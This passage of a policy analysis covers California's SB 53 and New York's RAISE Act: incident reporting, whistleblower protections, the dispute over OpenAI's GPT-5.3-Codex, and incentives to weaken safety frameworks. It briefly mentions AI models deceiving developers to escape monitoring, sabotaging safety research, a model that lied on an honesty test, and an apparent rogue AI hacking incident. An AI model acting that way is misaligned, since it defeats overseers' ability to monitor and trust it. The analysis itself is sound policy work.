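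An enacted minimum rule can be too narrow to cover incidents like the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the state did not consider it serious enough for SB 53's reporting duty. The law mostly counts events that kill or injure someone or cause a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also counts a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. A late amendment limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. New York copied California's definition. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and a broader California bill, told Pho that settling for SB 53 had been a mistake.

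### Protection for safety staff

SB 53's whistleblower section, the part that most directly concerns internal advocates, protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or make them sign a contract that forbids such reports.

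Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company has to give an employee who makes a report monthly updates on its response, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. A researcher whose manager ignores a warning therefore has a legal route to the board.

If an employee sues and shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This is a demanding standard, and the burden of meeting it falls on the company, which holds the records.

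SB 53 does not protect disclosures to private organisations or journalists, though that is where protection might have mattered most in 2026. Tomek Korbak says that OpenAI fired him over how he communicated with METR, a private evaluator. The law could protect an employee in his position who raised concerns with managers, but the employee would have to show that those concerns contributed to the firing.

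### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity risk in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, then accused OpenAI of breaking the law. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, called the case a possible first test of SB 53.

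The Midas Project argued that under the framework, a high cybersecurity rating required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for example by deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put these in place before the release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. The company said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report that accompanied the model. OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it relied on indirect tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Both indicated that the model lacked this ability.

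Critics rejected both parts of this defence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, thought the framework was not ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and less capable OpenAI model already led public rankings for completing tasks independently. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which presents the Midas Project's side, notes that the company conceded in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

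SB 53 gives a company a defence for a misleading statement about its framework if the statement was reasonable and made in good faith, but no such defence for failing to follow the framework. OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would therefore not settle whether it had followed its framework, and a court would still have to decide what the framework's wording meant. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it and an unclear penal law in favour of the accused. A company policy that a statute makes binding resembles both.

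No court has had to choose, and no official action over GPT-5.3-Codex has become public. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September Attorney General Rob Bonta said his team was "looking very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026). The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes a formal investigation announced in August, but that investigation concerns the Hugging Face incident.

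A similar argument began in July, when Calvin and the Midas Project's founder told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the Hugging Face incident seemed to have reached the framework's "critical" level, at which OpenAI had promised not to continue development without certain safeguards. Less than two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical abilities in its model Astra, and it slowed its own work. The framework's wording was clearer at that level, and OpenAI had just suffered a public failure, so the episode does not show that fear of SB 53 was why OpenAI slowed down.

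These disputes also gave safety staff's judgements a legal use. When the Safety Advisory Group agreed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, its opinion became part of OpenAI's legal defence. This makes the group harder for executives to ignore, but it also gives executives more reason to want the group to reach a particular conclusion.

### Whether the duty encourages weaker frameworks

A company that must obey its own framework has a reason to promise less in it. Suppose the trust that a strict promise earns from customers and employees is worth $20 million a year to a company, and the company has a 10 percent chance each year of breaking the promise. If breaking it costs $50 million in bad publicity, the expected cost is $5 million a year and the company will make the promise. A fine of $1 million raises the expected cost to only $5.1 million. But if an official finding of a violation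 also helped other plaintiffs win $200 million, the expected cost would be about $25 million, and the company would do better to promise less.

On these invented numbers, SB 53's fine is too small to discourage companies from making strict promises or from breaking them. Other lawsuits could have a much larger effect, and SB 53 expressly leaves other legal duties and remedies in place.

Anthropic's conduct is the best evidence that companies respond in this way. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. Anthropic's more detailed promises stayed in the voluntary policy, and two months later it removed the promise to pause. OpenAI published a separate legal framework in May 2026, three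 months after the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, though European deadlines that summer may explain the timing just as well.

Despite the split, the law still applies in part to the voluntary policies. SB 53 also bans misleading statements by a developer about how it manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. Anthropic could be liable for misdescribing its Responsible Scaling Policy, though not for weakening it openly. The policy had also come under pressure before any law made such documents binding. Holden Karnofsky said the original version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities".

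The duty probably helps with less careful companies. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test called MASK. According to Gallagher, a week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time, and said the rule did not apply to a model meant for coding. Since January 2026 a developer covered by SB 53 has risked a lawsuit for such a release. It could still avoid the lawsuit by rewriting the rule first and explaining the change within 30 days.

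A law could close that route by setting minimum content for the frameworks. Gallagher suggests following financial accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. Outside audits alone would not be enough, because an auditor would pass a company that complied with an undemanding framework. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, considers SB 53's lack of detailed standards a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to specify the best methods. Gallagher and Ball could both be right if the legislature sets the goals and leaves technical standards to a body that can revise them quickly.

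Some companies now say they want stricter minimum rules. In August 2026 OpenAI said that SB 53 should go further, although it had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. One expert told Fortune (2026) that a stronger law might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI made the statement a month after the Hugging Face incident, when it had reason to show that it took safety seriously.

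New York's new office will have some of the powers that California lacks. From January 2027 it can make rules to carry out the RAISE Act and consider requiring companies to report or publish more. It could decide that a framework as thin as the one Gallagher describes does not explain the company's methods "in detail". The act does not clearly let the office choose the safeguards, so a safety researcher who wants a stronger safeguard will still have to persuade the company to write it into its framework.
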